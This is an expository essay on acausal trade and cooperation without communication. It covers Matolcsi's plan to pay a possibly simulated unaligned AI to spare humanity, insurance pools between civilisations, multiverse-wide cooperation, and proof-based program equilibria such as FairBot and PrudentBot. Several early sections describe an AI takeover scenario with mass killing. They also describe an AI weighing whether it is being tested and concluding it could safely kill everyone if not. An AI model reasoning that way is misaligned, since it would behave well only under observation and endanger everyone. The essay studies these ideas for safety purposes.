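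The blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) points out the same structure in a philosophical puzzle about humans. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagined a villain who is about to attack Earth when he receives a message saying that somebody has made a perfect duplicate of him, in a perfect replica of his base, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. The villain can't tell whether he is the original. Elga concluded that a rational villain would surrender, but wasn't "entirely comfortable" with this. The blogger suspected that Elga himself wouldn't have surrendered.

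An earlier post on the same blog, *Things that could go wrong*, listed ways in which an AI might be impossible to deter:

- It might destroy the world before it thinks about simulations.
- Its way of reasoning might wrongly rule them out.
- Its makers, sure that their own world is real, might program it to believe the same.
- It might have evolved to act as though its world is real because that was usually useful.
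- It might create many simulated copies of itself.
- Its goals might concern only things outside any simulation, or include a refusal to let anyone manipulate it.

The blogger thought the chance of success was small but not negligible. The list still applies to Matolcsi's version. It describes facts about an AI that would make the deal fail and that people today cannot check.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses a related possibility, which he calls "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation may try to please the simulators even if nobody ever builds a simulation, because its beliefs about who might be watching are enough to motivate it.

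### Coordinating on common knowledge

Two agents can coordinate without detailed models of each other by using what they both know they share. Suppose Ada and Ben are in separate rooms and know only that each can make what the other wants with little effort. They can each apply a small decision procedure to that knowledge to work out what two people in their position should do. The result is that each should make what the other wants, and each then does their half.

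The procedure works like an arbitrator both have agreed to obey. It can be much simpler than either of them, because it contains only their common knowledge. Instead of predicting everything Ben thinks, Ada only has to know that he will follow the ruling, that he knows she will follow it, and so on.

That is a smaller demand than Soares's, but of the same kind. Ada still has to know that Ben will obey the ruling, since a clever cheat could also work out what it is. Matolcsi's descendants can learn whether the AI will obey by watching it, but the AI can't watch them, so it has to rely on what it knows about people.

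The parties also have to arrive at the same ruling without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people are often surprisingly good at this. He asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. A choice that people converge on because each expects the other to find it obvious is now called a *focal point*.

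*The Nature of Salience* (Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, 1994) compared two groups' answers to the same open-ended questions. The 88 people in one group could give any answer they liked, while the 90 in the other tried to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't communicate with.

| Asked to name any | Most common answer when free to choose | Most common answer when trying to match |
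|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose, 35% | Rose, 67% |
| Colour | Blue, 39% | Red, 59% |
| Number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |
| Day of the year | 25 December, 6% | 25 December, 44% |
| Year | 1971, 8% | 1990, 61% |

People who wanted to match gave different answers from people who chose freely, so they weren't only reporting their own favourites. Their most common number was 1 instead of 7, their most common colour was red instead of blue, and they agreed on a year far more often. They still often failed to match. If two thirds of people say "rose", the chance that two people picked at random both say it is only about 44%.

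Matolcsi's AI has an easier task in one respect. In these experiments both partners had to guess what the other had in mind, but here only the AI has to guess, because the descendants can watch what it does. It doesn't need to share human tastes to guess, just as somebody who hates roses can still write "rose". An AI that learned from human writing has a good idea of what people find obvious, although its guesses may be worse for people who live a million years from now.

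More importantly, nobody in the experiments had anything to gain by cheating, unlike in a trade. A player who wrote "tulip" only made a match less likely, but the AI gains a planet by breaking the deal if it is in the real world. A focal point can help settle the terms, such as that the AI should spare the living people and not just keep records of them, but the AI's reason to accept those terms has to come from the ten planets.

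### Specifying the request

Soares argued that people couldn't specify what they want from an AI even if the AI were willing to provide it. Matolcsi replies that the AI only has to predict what the human descendants judging it would reward. Nobody has to write a definition in advance, because the descendants look at the result and decide whether it is good enough. An AI gains nothing by exploiting a loophole in the wording of his post if the descendants would object.

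He also asks for something modest. He wants people to stay alive on Earth, bring up children and carry on improving the place. He doesn't ask the AI to create the best possible future, which he agrees may be very hard to define. Two people could disagree completely about the best possible future and still agree on whether an AI had left everybody alone. To help the AI with its prediction, he gives some provisional prices:

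- He would pay 10 planets for leaving humanity alone, and deduct from this in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over.
- He would still pay 2 planets if it permanently left some human population alive and free.
- If it killed people physically but ran their scanned minds in a virtual world, he would pay 2 planets, provided that his superintelligent advisers were satisfied that the copies had experiences like the originals.
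- He would add up to 10 planets for improvements to Earth, if he approved of them in the future and the people living there didn't really object. He would judge these conservatively, by what people in 2024 would have accepted.

Losing a few planets matters much less to the AI than a slightly better chance of being the first AI to win control of everything, so it has little reason to be gentle during the takeover itself. Matolcsi expects that it wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason but might well bomb the United States if this would help it win. Even if his argument is right, very many people could die.

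The reply about specification is less convincing when he asks more of the AI. He thinks people might persuade a young AI that cares only about its own survival or some limited task to build an AI that shares human values and hand over power to it. The new AI would have to protect the old one and leave it room to finish its task. In return, the descendants would guarantee the old AI's survival. If the old AI only spared people, the descendants would keep it running with a probability of 50%, and if it harmed people unnecessarily, with a probability of at most 25%.

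Matolcsi has no clear definition of an AI that shares human values. He trusts the descendants to have one and the AI to predict it. But the AI would have to deliver everything humanity wants, so a small error could ruin the result, whereas an AI that only has to leave people alone can get many details wrong without failing. A commenter added that other civilisations could make the same offer to an AI so easily influenced, and that it can't give everything to all of them. Matolcsi agreed that this made the larger bargain less likely to work.

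### What humans would refuse to simulate

An AI that knows a lot about people can sometimes use that knowledge to work out that it isn't in a test. If the descendants decided that creating conscious AIs for an experiment was wrong, a conscious AI that knew this would conclude that its world was real and that it could safely kill everyone. Matolcsi therefore thinks the descendants must be willing to create AIs that may be conscious, and that they would owe those AIs a life worth having, even the ones that fail the test.

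The simulated people are less of a problem, because the AI can't tell whether they are conscious. He would prefer that they have no experiences or that willing actors from outside the simulation play them. If the AI could tell whether they were conscious, the descendants would have to create real people and give them an afterlife good enough that they were glad to have lived.

Matolcsi can't find a way around the case of an AI that is constantly miserable but doesn't want to be switched off, because it still wants to turn the universe into paperclips. Decent people would never create such a being in a test, so if one existed, it could infer that nobody was testing it. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely, and he would accept this gap in the scheme rather than allow the descendants to create lives of permanent misery.

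A similar problem arises if the AI's goals are repugnant, since it would then doubt that humans would ever give it what it wants. Their descendants could offer a substitute. If the AI loved hunting foxes, for example, they might give it 30 planets of robot foxes that feel nothing instead of 10 planets of real ones. Some goals may have no acceptable substitute, and an AI with such a goal would have no reason to spare anyone.

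### Simulators who want something else

Soares agrees that he may have copies in simulations, though he thinks they carry little weight compared with the original. But he sees "no particular reason" to expect the people running them to reward a paperclip-maker for being nice to humans. They might want something else entirely. (His remark that another AI might want giant gold obelisks instead of paperclips raises a different problem, which is how the descendants would know what to pay.)

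In reply, Matolcsi considers who would simulate Earth just as humans are building advanced AI. The most obvious candidates are humanity's descendants and an AI that defeated humanity, and he thinks the descendants have at least as good a reason to run the simulation. If so, an AI that might be in such a simulation should think the probability that its simulators are friendly to humans is at least as high as the probability that humanity, rather than an AI, ends up controlling the universe.

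Commenters pointed out that a paperclip-maker that had won could run its own tests, simulating young AIs and rewarding those that made paperclips. Matolcsi doubts that its rewards would be large enough to compete, because an AI that values planets only by how many paperclips they yield would see Earth as just another planet, while many humans would give up far more than one planet to save it.

How much the other simulators matter depends on what they want. A simple extension of the earlier formula shows this. Let h be the probability of a test that pays 10 planets for sparing people, k the probability of a test that pays 10 planets for something that requires killing them, and c the probability that the world is real. Sparing people is better for the AI when

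10h > 10k + c.

Suppose h is 20%, k is 5% and c is 75%. The left side is then 2 and the right side is 1.25, so the AI should spare humans. If k rises to 15% and c falls to 65%, the right side becomes 2.15 and the AI should not. The formula leaves out simulators who would reward something compatible with human life, or who would reward nothing. The objection therefore works only if a large share of possible simulators want humans out of the way, or at least want Earth for something else. It isn't enough that there are many possible simulators with many possible aims.

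Matolcsi accepts that the AI might think of so many reasons for simulating Earth that humanity's descendants no longer stand out. It might then ignore all simulators, or try to please other simulators who don't care about people. He thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

He also applies the argument to people, who may be in a simulation too but have no comparable clue about what their simulators would want from them. The best he can suggest is ordinary morality. The AI is in a better position because it can study humans, the species from which its most likely simulators descend.

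### Crows, whales and crocodiles

One commenter asked why humans should be the only species to benefit. If an AI ought to please the civilisation that humans might have founded, perhaps humans ought to please the civilisations that crows, whales, elephants or Neanderthals might have founded in other histories. An AI could try to model those civilisations too.

Matolcsi agreed that people should treat animals well and that the argument adds a little to the case for it. But he doubted that a civilisation of intelligent crows would care much about ordinary crows in other worlds, since humans don't care much more about baboons than about hippos. Humanity's descendants, by contrast, may include people who lived through the arrival of advanced AI and remember being afraid that it would kill their families. Crows 50 million years ago didn't fear losing to the primates or wish that their descendants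 would reward the primates for mercy.

The commenter imagined that in the Triassic period, relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of eventually producing a civilisation with an aligned AI, and humans only a 0.01% chance. The crocodile civilisation would then control 2,000 times as many worlds, so it would seem worthwhile for an AI to find out what that civilisation wanted. The commenter accepted that humans might be easier to model because the AI has real ones to study, but thought that starting to trade acausally with humanity's descendants was a bigger step than extending that trade to the descendants of crows.

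The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Matolcsi can't rely only on humans being the most likely species to succeed. The evidence available to the AI gives him a better answer. The AI can study living crocodiles, but it would learn little about the values of a civilisation their relatives might have founded. Humans have language, and some of them have written down what they would trade for. The deadline also favours humans, because an AI that waits to commit until it can model every possible civilisation has already broken the terms of their offer.

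Most of these other civilisations would not give the AI a reason not to spare humanity, either. If the descendants of crows wanted the AI to spare crows, it could spare both crows and people on the same planet. A civilisation would pose a problem only if it wanted Earth for something incompatible with human life and the AI could guess what that was.

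## The view that a rough idea of the possible partners is enough

Matolcsi's AI has to study humans because their descendants would reward it. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes cooperation in which nobody studies any particular partner. If the universe is large enough, it contains many civilisations that will never be in contact, and some of their members think about decisions much as some people on Earth do. One person's choice is then evidence about what all these similar reasoners choose. Oesterheld argues that each of them should therefore serve an average of all their values. This requires only a rough idea of how common different values are.

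### An average of everyone's values

Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and whose world has almost none left. They can either reduce suffering by one more unit or create 100 units of things that other reasoners value, such as art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of art but also of misery that would be easy to relieve. Each can do far more for the other's values than for their own. Neither knows that the other exists, but each can guess that people in the other's position do. If they think alike, the first person's decision to create art is evidence that someone in the other world will relieve suffering.

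An agent can have reason to help others who will never be able to repay it, because its choice to help is evidence that other agents will help it without being repaid. But helping is worthwhile only if those it helps include agents who reason this way.

Suppose that 60% of similar reasoners care about welfare, 30% about art and 10% about wilderness. A civilisation can use a spare planet to produce 10 units of welfare, 25 of art or 40 of wilderness. The options score 6, 7.5 and 4 when weighted by how common each value is, so the civilisation should produce art, even if its own members love wilderness.

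Agents who reason alike can't gain by each giving their own values a little extra weight, because the others would do the same. If two of them each choose between 100 units for themselves and 101 for the other, favouring themselves leaves both with 100 instead of 101. Dennis can't gain from the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" either, because the reasons that lead him to it would lead Dana to exempt Dana.

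### How much correlation it takes

Oesterheld adapts Hofstadter's game for 20 players. Each player either gives every other player $2 or takes $5 for themselves. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Cooperating costs a player $5 and brings in an extra 19 × 2 × d dollars, where d is again the resulting rise in every other player's chance of cooperating, so it pays when d exceeds 5/38, or about 13%.

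In a large universe, a much weaker correlation could be enough. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, but that our cooperation makes each of the remaining billion 1% more likely to cooperate. Ten million more agents then cooperate, and it doesn't matter that many others benefit without giving anything back.

Large numbers help less than this suggests, because some of the correlated reasoners share one's own values. Return to Ada and Ben, who can each give up one of their own favourites to make three of the other's, and suppose that there are N other Adas and N Bens scattered across the universe. Let a be the amount by which her cooperating raises each other Ada's chance of cooperating, and b the amount by which it raises each Ben's. She gains 3Nb gardens from the Bens, but loses Na gardens that other Adas would have made, as well as her own. Cooperating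 is better when

3Nb > 1 + Na.

If a and b are equal, each must exceed 1/(2N), which is 50% with one other Ada and one Ben, 0.05% with a thousand of each, and one in two billion with a billion of each. As the numbers grow, the loss of Ada's own garden becomes trivial, but the loss of the other Adas' gardens doesn't. When N is very large, b only has to be more than a third of a. Even a very weak correlation is therefore enough if it is about as strong with Bens as with Adas, but a strong correlation among Adas is no use if it barely extends to Bens.

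Oesterheld is sceptical of the objection that people correlate only with near copies of themselves, who mostly share their values, because agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory. That is plausible, but nobody has measured either a or b. He also doubts that many reasoners would do the opposite of whatever he does. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree, so negative correlations can't dominate a large group.

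### When knowing the other's choice does harm

Some knowledge of the other players makes cooperation harder, or as Oesterheld puts it, "lack of knowledge is evidential power." Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who can predict almost perfectly how people play the 20-player game. When a player arrives to post a card marked C, for cooperate, the postal worker hands it back and tells them that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player now expects $7 from defecting and $2 from cooperating, and can learn almost nothing more about the others from their own choice. All the players hear similar forecasts, so nearly all of them defect and end up with far less than the $38 each could have had.

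This is compatible with Soares's demand for inspection, which is meant to show whether Ben's choice depends on Ada's. If she learns only what he will choose, she has no more reason to cooperate with him than with the cooperate-rock, unless she has already committed to ignoring that information.

People do behave differently when they know the other player's choice. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had people play the prisoner's dilemma, sometimes telling them beforehand what the other player had chosen and sometimes not. The same people played under both conditions. Oesterheld quotes the rates from a later summary of the experiment:

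| What the player knew | Defected | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 97% | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 84% | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's choice | 63% | 37% |

When players didn't know the other player's choice, only 63% defected. If they had treated that choice as fixed and weighed the two possibilities, the share should have been between 84% and 97%.

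Oesterheld points out that his kind of reasoning would produce this pattern, since a player's choice is better evidence about the other player's choice when that choice is still unknown. A concern for fairness wouldn't, because fair-minded players should cooperate most with somebody they know has cooperated. Shafir and Tversky instead suggest that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility in turn. The rates fit both explanations. Even if some players did take their own choice as evidence, they may have been wrong about how strong that evidence was.

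Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this kind. Someone who cooperates because of his argument therefore learns little about the average person, who has never heard it or doesn't accept it. The relevant group is the much smaller one that takes such arguments seriously.

### Guessing at distant values

These reasoners also have to work out what the others want. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. If the values of distant agents are just as fragile, an attempt to serve them could produce something nobody wants.

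Oesterheld thinks this overstates the problem, since a universe of repetitive happiness would still be much better than one full of suffering. More importantly, a cooperator doesn't have to satisfy any particular species. If the values of evolved beings fill a continuous region, a cooperator who aims at one set of values and narrowly misses will benefit a slightly different group. But a near miss may benefit nobody if those values form small clusters with empty space between them.

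Oesterheld has no data to show which picture is right, but he leans towards the continuous region because a large enough universe should contain cultures that fill the gaps between Earth's religions and political camps. He hopes that research on how biological and cultural evolution shape morality can provide at least weak evidence about the rest. Some agents would remain impossible to help. His example is a species that cares only about its own members and could not exist under our laws of physics.

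People may also be clueless about distant values, meaning they can't say whether an act would do more good than harm. Suppose the chance that it helps could reasonably be anywhere between 40% and 60%. Adding a billion similar reasoners doesn't narrow that range, because they have much the same evidence. They are also likely to make the same mistake, so if the act is harmful, the harm happens a billion times over.

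Oesterheld's practical advice is therefore modest. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that humanity's wiser descendants take up the idea. People can do these things without knowing much about alien values, but doing them leaves most of the trading to somebody better informed. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where some of this research took place, has since moved on to other work, and its *Overview* describes the topic as "not currently one of our research priorities".

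### Agreeing on one compromise

The spare planet example used comparable units for welfare, art and wilderness, but no natural unit exists. Doubling every number on the art lovers' scale leaves their preferences unchanged but doubles their influence on the average. One solution is to adjust everyone's scale by a common rule, such as giving every scale the same range.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Johannes Treutlein proves that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their values to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. But he argues against setting the weights by rescaling their values, since this can leave some cooperators worse off than if they had never joined. He instead treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem.

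In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so x units spent on them in one place are worth √(2x) to him. Many deals make both of them better off than working alone:

| | Alice spends on Bob's goals | Bob spends on his own goals | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
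| No deal | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Deal that favours Alice | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Deal that favours Bob | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.8 |

Alice and Bob can't negotiate, so each has to guess which deal the other will act on. Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains, could be a focal point because it follows from a few plausible principles that distant reasoners might also discover.

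In Treutlein's full model, each player knows its own type, meaning its values and circumstances, but not the other players' types. All the players know which types are possible and what each type wants and can do. They start from the same probabilities for the types, and each player updates these after learning its own type. Treutlein assumes that there are finitely many players, that each can stick to a one-off compromise, and that the value of what happens in one universe adds to the value of what happens in the others. He leaves aside how anyone could tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other.

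No player has to identify a specific partner, but all players need the same list of possible partners and the same starting probabilities, which is much more than a rough idea. Treutlein describes removing the assumption of shared probabilities as an important task for future work.

What a player can gain depends on how many of the others it believes to be of a different type. If it thinks that everyone shares its own type, there is nobody to trade with. Suppose there are two types with equal resources, and that the value of resources spent on either type's goals grows with their square root. If each type expects the other to be rarer, the best symmetrical compromise shrinks quickly:

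| Share of others each type believes to be the other type | Resources each gives to the other's goals | Gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Armstrong had already noticed this "double decrease". Because the other side seems rarer, each side gives less and expects less in return. The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do with logarithmic returns.

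Treutlein also proves that any outcome that makes some players better off than working alone, and none worse off, can be a dependency equilibrium. This is a shared set of beliefs about how everyone's actions go together, under which no player expects to do better by choosing differently. Cooperation is therefore consistent with everyone pursuing their own goals. But so many compromises qualify that Alice can't use the theorem to predict which one Bob will choose. The Nash bargaining solution has a further weakness when there are more than two players, because some of them may do better by leaving and compromising among themselves.

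Working out how others would respond is also harder than the model suggests. Alice's estimate of what Bob will do depends on how she would respond to him, and his estimate depends on her in the same way. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's work, linked this difficulty to his doubts that the idea has practical implications for humans.

### Insurance between civilisations

Oesterheld's reasoners trade because they want different things. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defended an *insurance pool*, a deal among civilisations that all want to avoid dying. None of them yet knows whether an unaligned AI will take over its planet. They agree, in effect, that those that stay in control will compensate the AIs on the other planets for sparing the inhabitants.

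Greenblatt imagines three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of a takeover. Their inhabitants would give as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. He doesn't say how much a rescue would require, so suppose that each one takes 1/2,000 of a planet's future resources and that the planets that avoid a takeover split this amount between them.

| Planets that succeed | Chance | Each successful planet pays | Planets whose people survive |
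|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | Nothing | 3 |
| 2 | 3 in 8 | 1/4,000 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | 1/1,000 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 in 8 | Nothing | 0 |

Each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%. A planet that succeeds gives up about 0.04% of its resources on average, and never more than 0.1%. A planet that would have refused to give up any resources gets no rescue if it fails.

Soares objected that the failures may be strongly correlated. If alignment is too hard for civilisations like ours, they will all fail and none will be left to contribute to the pool. In the extreme case, a single coin toss decides the fate of all three planets, and the pool adds nothing to the original 50%.

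Greenblatt replied that the pool would work unless the correlation was nearly perfect. He understood Soares to put the chance of a takeover at about 85%. He thought that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than one in a thousand civilisations that now look as competent as ours would succeed. If a rescue takes a millionth of a civilisation's resources, one survivor could save 999 others with about 0.1% of what it has. Soares still thought there was a decent chance that the correlation was too strong, so they disagreed about what share of worlds survive rather than about how insurance works.

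### The smoker and the ten-year-old

Soares also argued that competent civilisations would refuse to insure reckless ones. People don't form an insurance pool against cancer with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. The smoker might say that they would all have joined before anyone knew who had a tumour, but the others can answer that they don't smoke. Somebody may still help him with his medical bills as charity.

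A high risk doesn't by itself make someone uninsurable. Suppose a careful civilisation has a 10% chance of failing and a reckless one has a 90% chance, independently of each other. They agree that if only one fails, the other will spend a millionth of its resources on rescuing it. The careful civilisation has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of having to rescue the other and a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of being rescued. It gives up less than a millionth of its resources on average, and its chance of survival rises from 90% to 91%. This is a good deal for anyone who badly wants to live, and the reckless civilisation could offer more of its own resources.

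If the reckless civilisation's chance of success is one in ten million, the careful one gives up about as much as before, but its chance of survival rises by only one in a hundred million. Soares's smoker is in roughly this position, because his tumour is already visible.

Greenblatt answered that the smoker should have joined at the age of ten, before he started smoking. Civilisations are still at that stage, since nobody yet knows which of them are competent. If each could find out, by thinking harder, whether its risk was 99.99999% or 0.0000001%, all of them would do better to make the deal before finding out. Greenblatt compared this to a society in which every child has a one in ten chance of becoming fabulously rich. Many children would promise a millionth of any future fortune in return for excellent health insurance if they stayed poor.

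Soares thought that a competent civilisation would be suspicious of an offer that lapses if anyone thinks about it too hard. It might notice better uses for its insurance budget. For instance, if a small group of rogues had once come close to launching an unaligned AI on its planet, the civilisation could work out what that AI would have wanted and pay it to spare the civilisation's own people in the histories where the rogues succeeded. Soares expected such opportunities to use up the budget before the civilisation insured any strangers.

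Greenblatt's pool would contain only civilisations that now look about as competent as ours. He said he wasn't trying to fool those that were clearly more competent. If humanity has a 15% chance of success, it would sometimes be the one that contributes, although it would have to honour the deal after learning that it had won.

Another commenter pointed out that the parties to the deal would be the aligned AIs that successful civilisations build, not present-day humans or aliens. Such an AI could take into account everything about a civilisation's physical history up to roughly the present without working out whether that history leads to success, much as someone can bet on a distant digit of pi without calculating it. The commenter acknowledged that an insurer might still want to know more, because people buy insurance to reduce risk and so may prefer partners who will actually be around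 to honour the deal. The commenter put the chance that some insurance deal would largely save humanity after a failure of alignment at 30%, assuming that nothing requiring fewer resources had already done so.

### The child and the fireman

Even if distant civilisations did rescue humanity, people's willingness to join a pool might have had nothing to do with it. Soares compares this to a child taking credit for being rescued by a fireman who would have come whatever the child had resolved to do. In the terms used for Ada and Ben, the rescue could be certain while d was zero. Soares accepts that civilisations somewhere may use their resources to save others, but he thinks they would be more likely to do it because they care than because of a trade.

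On Greenblatt's 15% estimate, humans have a larger part than the child. In the worlds where they succeed, they are the firemen, and what they resolve now may affect what their successors do. But this connects humans only with their own successors, and a trade also requires that the aliens' decision to rescue humans depends on whether humans would have given something in return. A successful civilisation with a superintelligent AI might be able to find that out by examining humanity closely, which is the kind of inspection Soares demands. Humans can't examine the aliens, so they can rely only on the chance that the aliens think as they do. Nobody has yet measured how similar two minds must be for that to be enough.

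## What proofs show about cooperating with an unfamiliar program

If Ada and Ben are computer programs, proofs can establish exactly how much each must see of the other. In a *program game*, each player writes a program that receives the other program's source code as input and then makes one move, cooperate or defect. The players need not have heard of each other, because the programs do all the inspecting during play.

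Suppose Ada and Ben submit programs to act for them, with the same payoffs as before (three each for mutual cooperation, one each for mutual defection). Their programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither person could have done better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) presents a program that makes cooperation an equilibrium. The program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If Ada and Ben both submit it, they get three each. If Ben submits anything else, even a program that differs by one character, Ada's program defects and he gets at most one, so he has no reason to switch.

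Tennenholtz also proved that similar programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what they could secure even if everyone else tried to minimize it. Ada's minimum is one garden. The possible equilibria therefore include mutual defection and a lopsided deal in which Ada always cooperates and Ben tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate, which gives her an average of 1.5 gardens and him 3.5. Authors who use this method therefore have to agree on the outcome as well as the program's text.

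A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is useless to strangers. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs will defect if one has an added comment, which doesn't change how it runs, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Two people who independently had Tennenholtz's idea would almost certainly write it differently, so their programs would defect against each other. Comparing two files is a shallow inspection, but it requires the programmers to agree on every character beforehand.

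A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if the other program does the same, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) replaced comparing programs' texts with searching for a proof. The paper's program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code a program's text as a number, which turns a claim about what the program does into a claim about numbers.

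FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, because there is a short proof that such a program cooperates. It defects against an unconditional defector, because sound axioms can't prove the false statement that the defector will cooperate. For the same reason, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

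If Ada and Ben each write a FairBot, the two programs cooperate. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch got this question wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face it.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a set of axioms can prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb showed that the axioms can then prove the statement itself. Axioms that could prove the "if" claim for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. This is surprising because it seems that trustworthy axioms ought to be able to prove the "if" claim for any statement.

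To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that Ada's program cooperates with Ben's, and B the statement that Ben's cooperates with Ada's.

1. Ada's program cooperates if B has a proof, so if B has a proof, A is true. In the same way, if A has a proof, B is true.
2. If A and B both have proofs, they are therefore both true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
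4. The axioms can prove step 3, because it follows from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, they can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

The argument uses only one fact about each program: it cooperates when it finds the proof. So Ada and Ben can write their programs in different languages and even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms include a common core strong enough for the argument.

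The result depends on what each program does when it finds no proof. Two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, because Löb's theorem now guarantees a proof of defection. This happens even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when this trusting program meets FairBot and both have the same limit on proof length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into an equally long proof of the opposite, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. If Ben had submitted the trusting program and Ada FairBot, he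 would get nothing and she would get four, although each program could read the other perfectly and neither author meant any harm.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and gets three gardens, when it could have had four by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake, and Soares takes the same view of cooperating with his cooperate-rock. They imagine somebody with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally, yet nobody thinks the host should cooperate in return by spreading the virus. The case would be different if the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly.

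Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator would cooperate even with the defector, so PrudentBot exploits it. FairBot would defect against the defector, and reasoning like that in the five steps above then leads PrudentBot to cooperate with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

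The defector test needs slightly stronger axioms. To prove that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search will fail. The search fails only if the axioms are consistent, since contradictory axioms prove everything, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test with an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent, without which it couldn't cooperate with itself.

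The table shows how many gardens Ada gets from each program if Ben writes his independently.

| Ada's program | Ben's always cooperates | Ben's always defects | Ben's is a FairBot | Ben's is a PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with exact copies | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The defector test is a rough check for dependence because it shows whether the other program's cooperation is conditional on anything. Barasz and colleagues proved that their kind of program needs such a check, because a program that checks only how the other will treat it can't both cooperate with FairBot and exploit an unconditional cooperator. So even with complete access to Ben's code, Ada's program has to work out what his would do in a situation that never arises.

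Ada has to choose her program before she knows anything about Ben's, and no program is best against everyone. For any two programs of this kind that ever behave differently, somebody could write a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. "TrollBot", for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector, so it defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they found no formal way to rule such programs out. PrudentBot is a good choice only if they are right about which programs are likely to turn up, so even with inspection, Ada still needs a rough idea of her possible partners.

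### Proofs of limited length

As defined so far, FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Critch limited the search to proofs of fewer than k characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem that still applies. Roughly, suppose the axioms can prove that, for every k, some claim about k is true if it has a proof within a certain length limit. If that limit grows fast enough with k, the axioms can prove the claim for every k above some threshold. Two FairBots with large enough search limits therefore cooperate.

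Ada and Ben don't have to choose the same limit or even write FairBots. The result covers any two programs that each cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, as long as each allows longer proofs when the other's code is longer. Strangers could plausibly arrive at this principle separately, though they couldn't separately write exactly the same code.

The search is still extremely slow because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues call it computationally impractical and work out the programs' behavior without running them.

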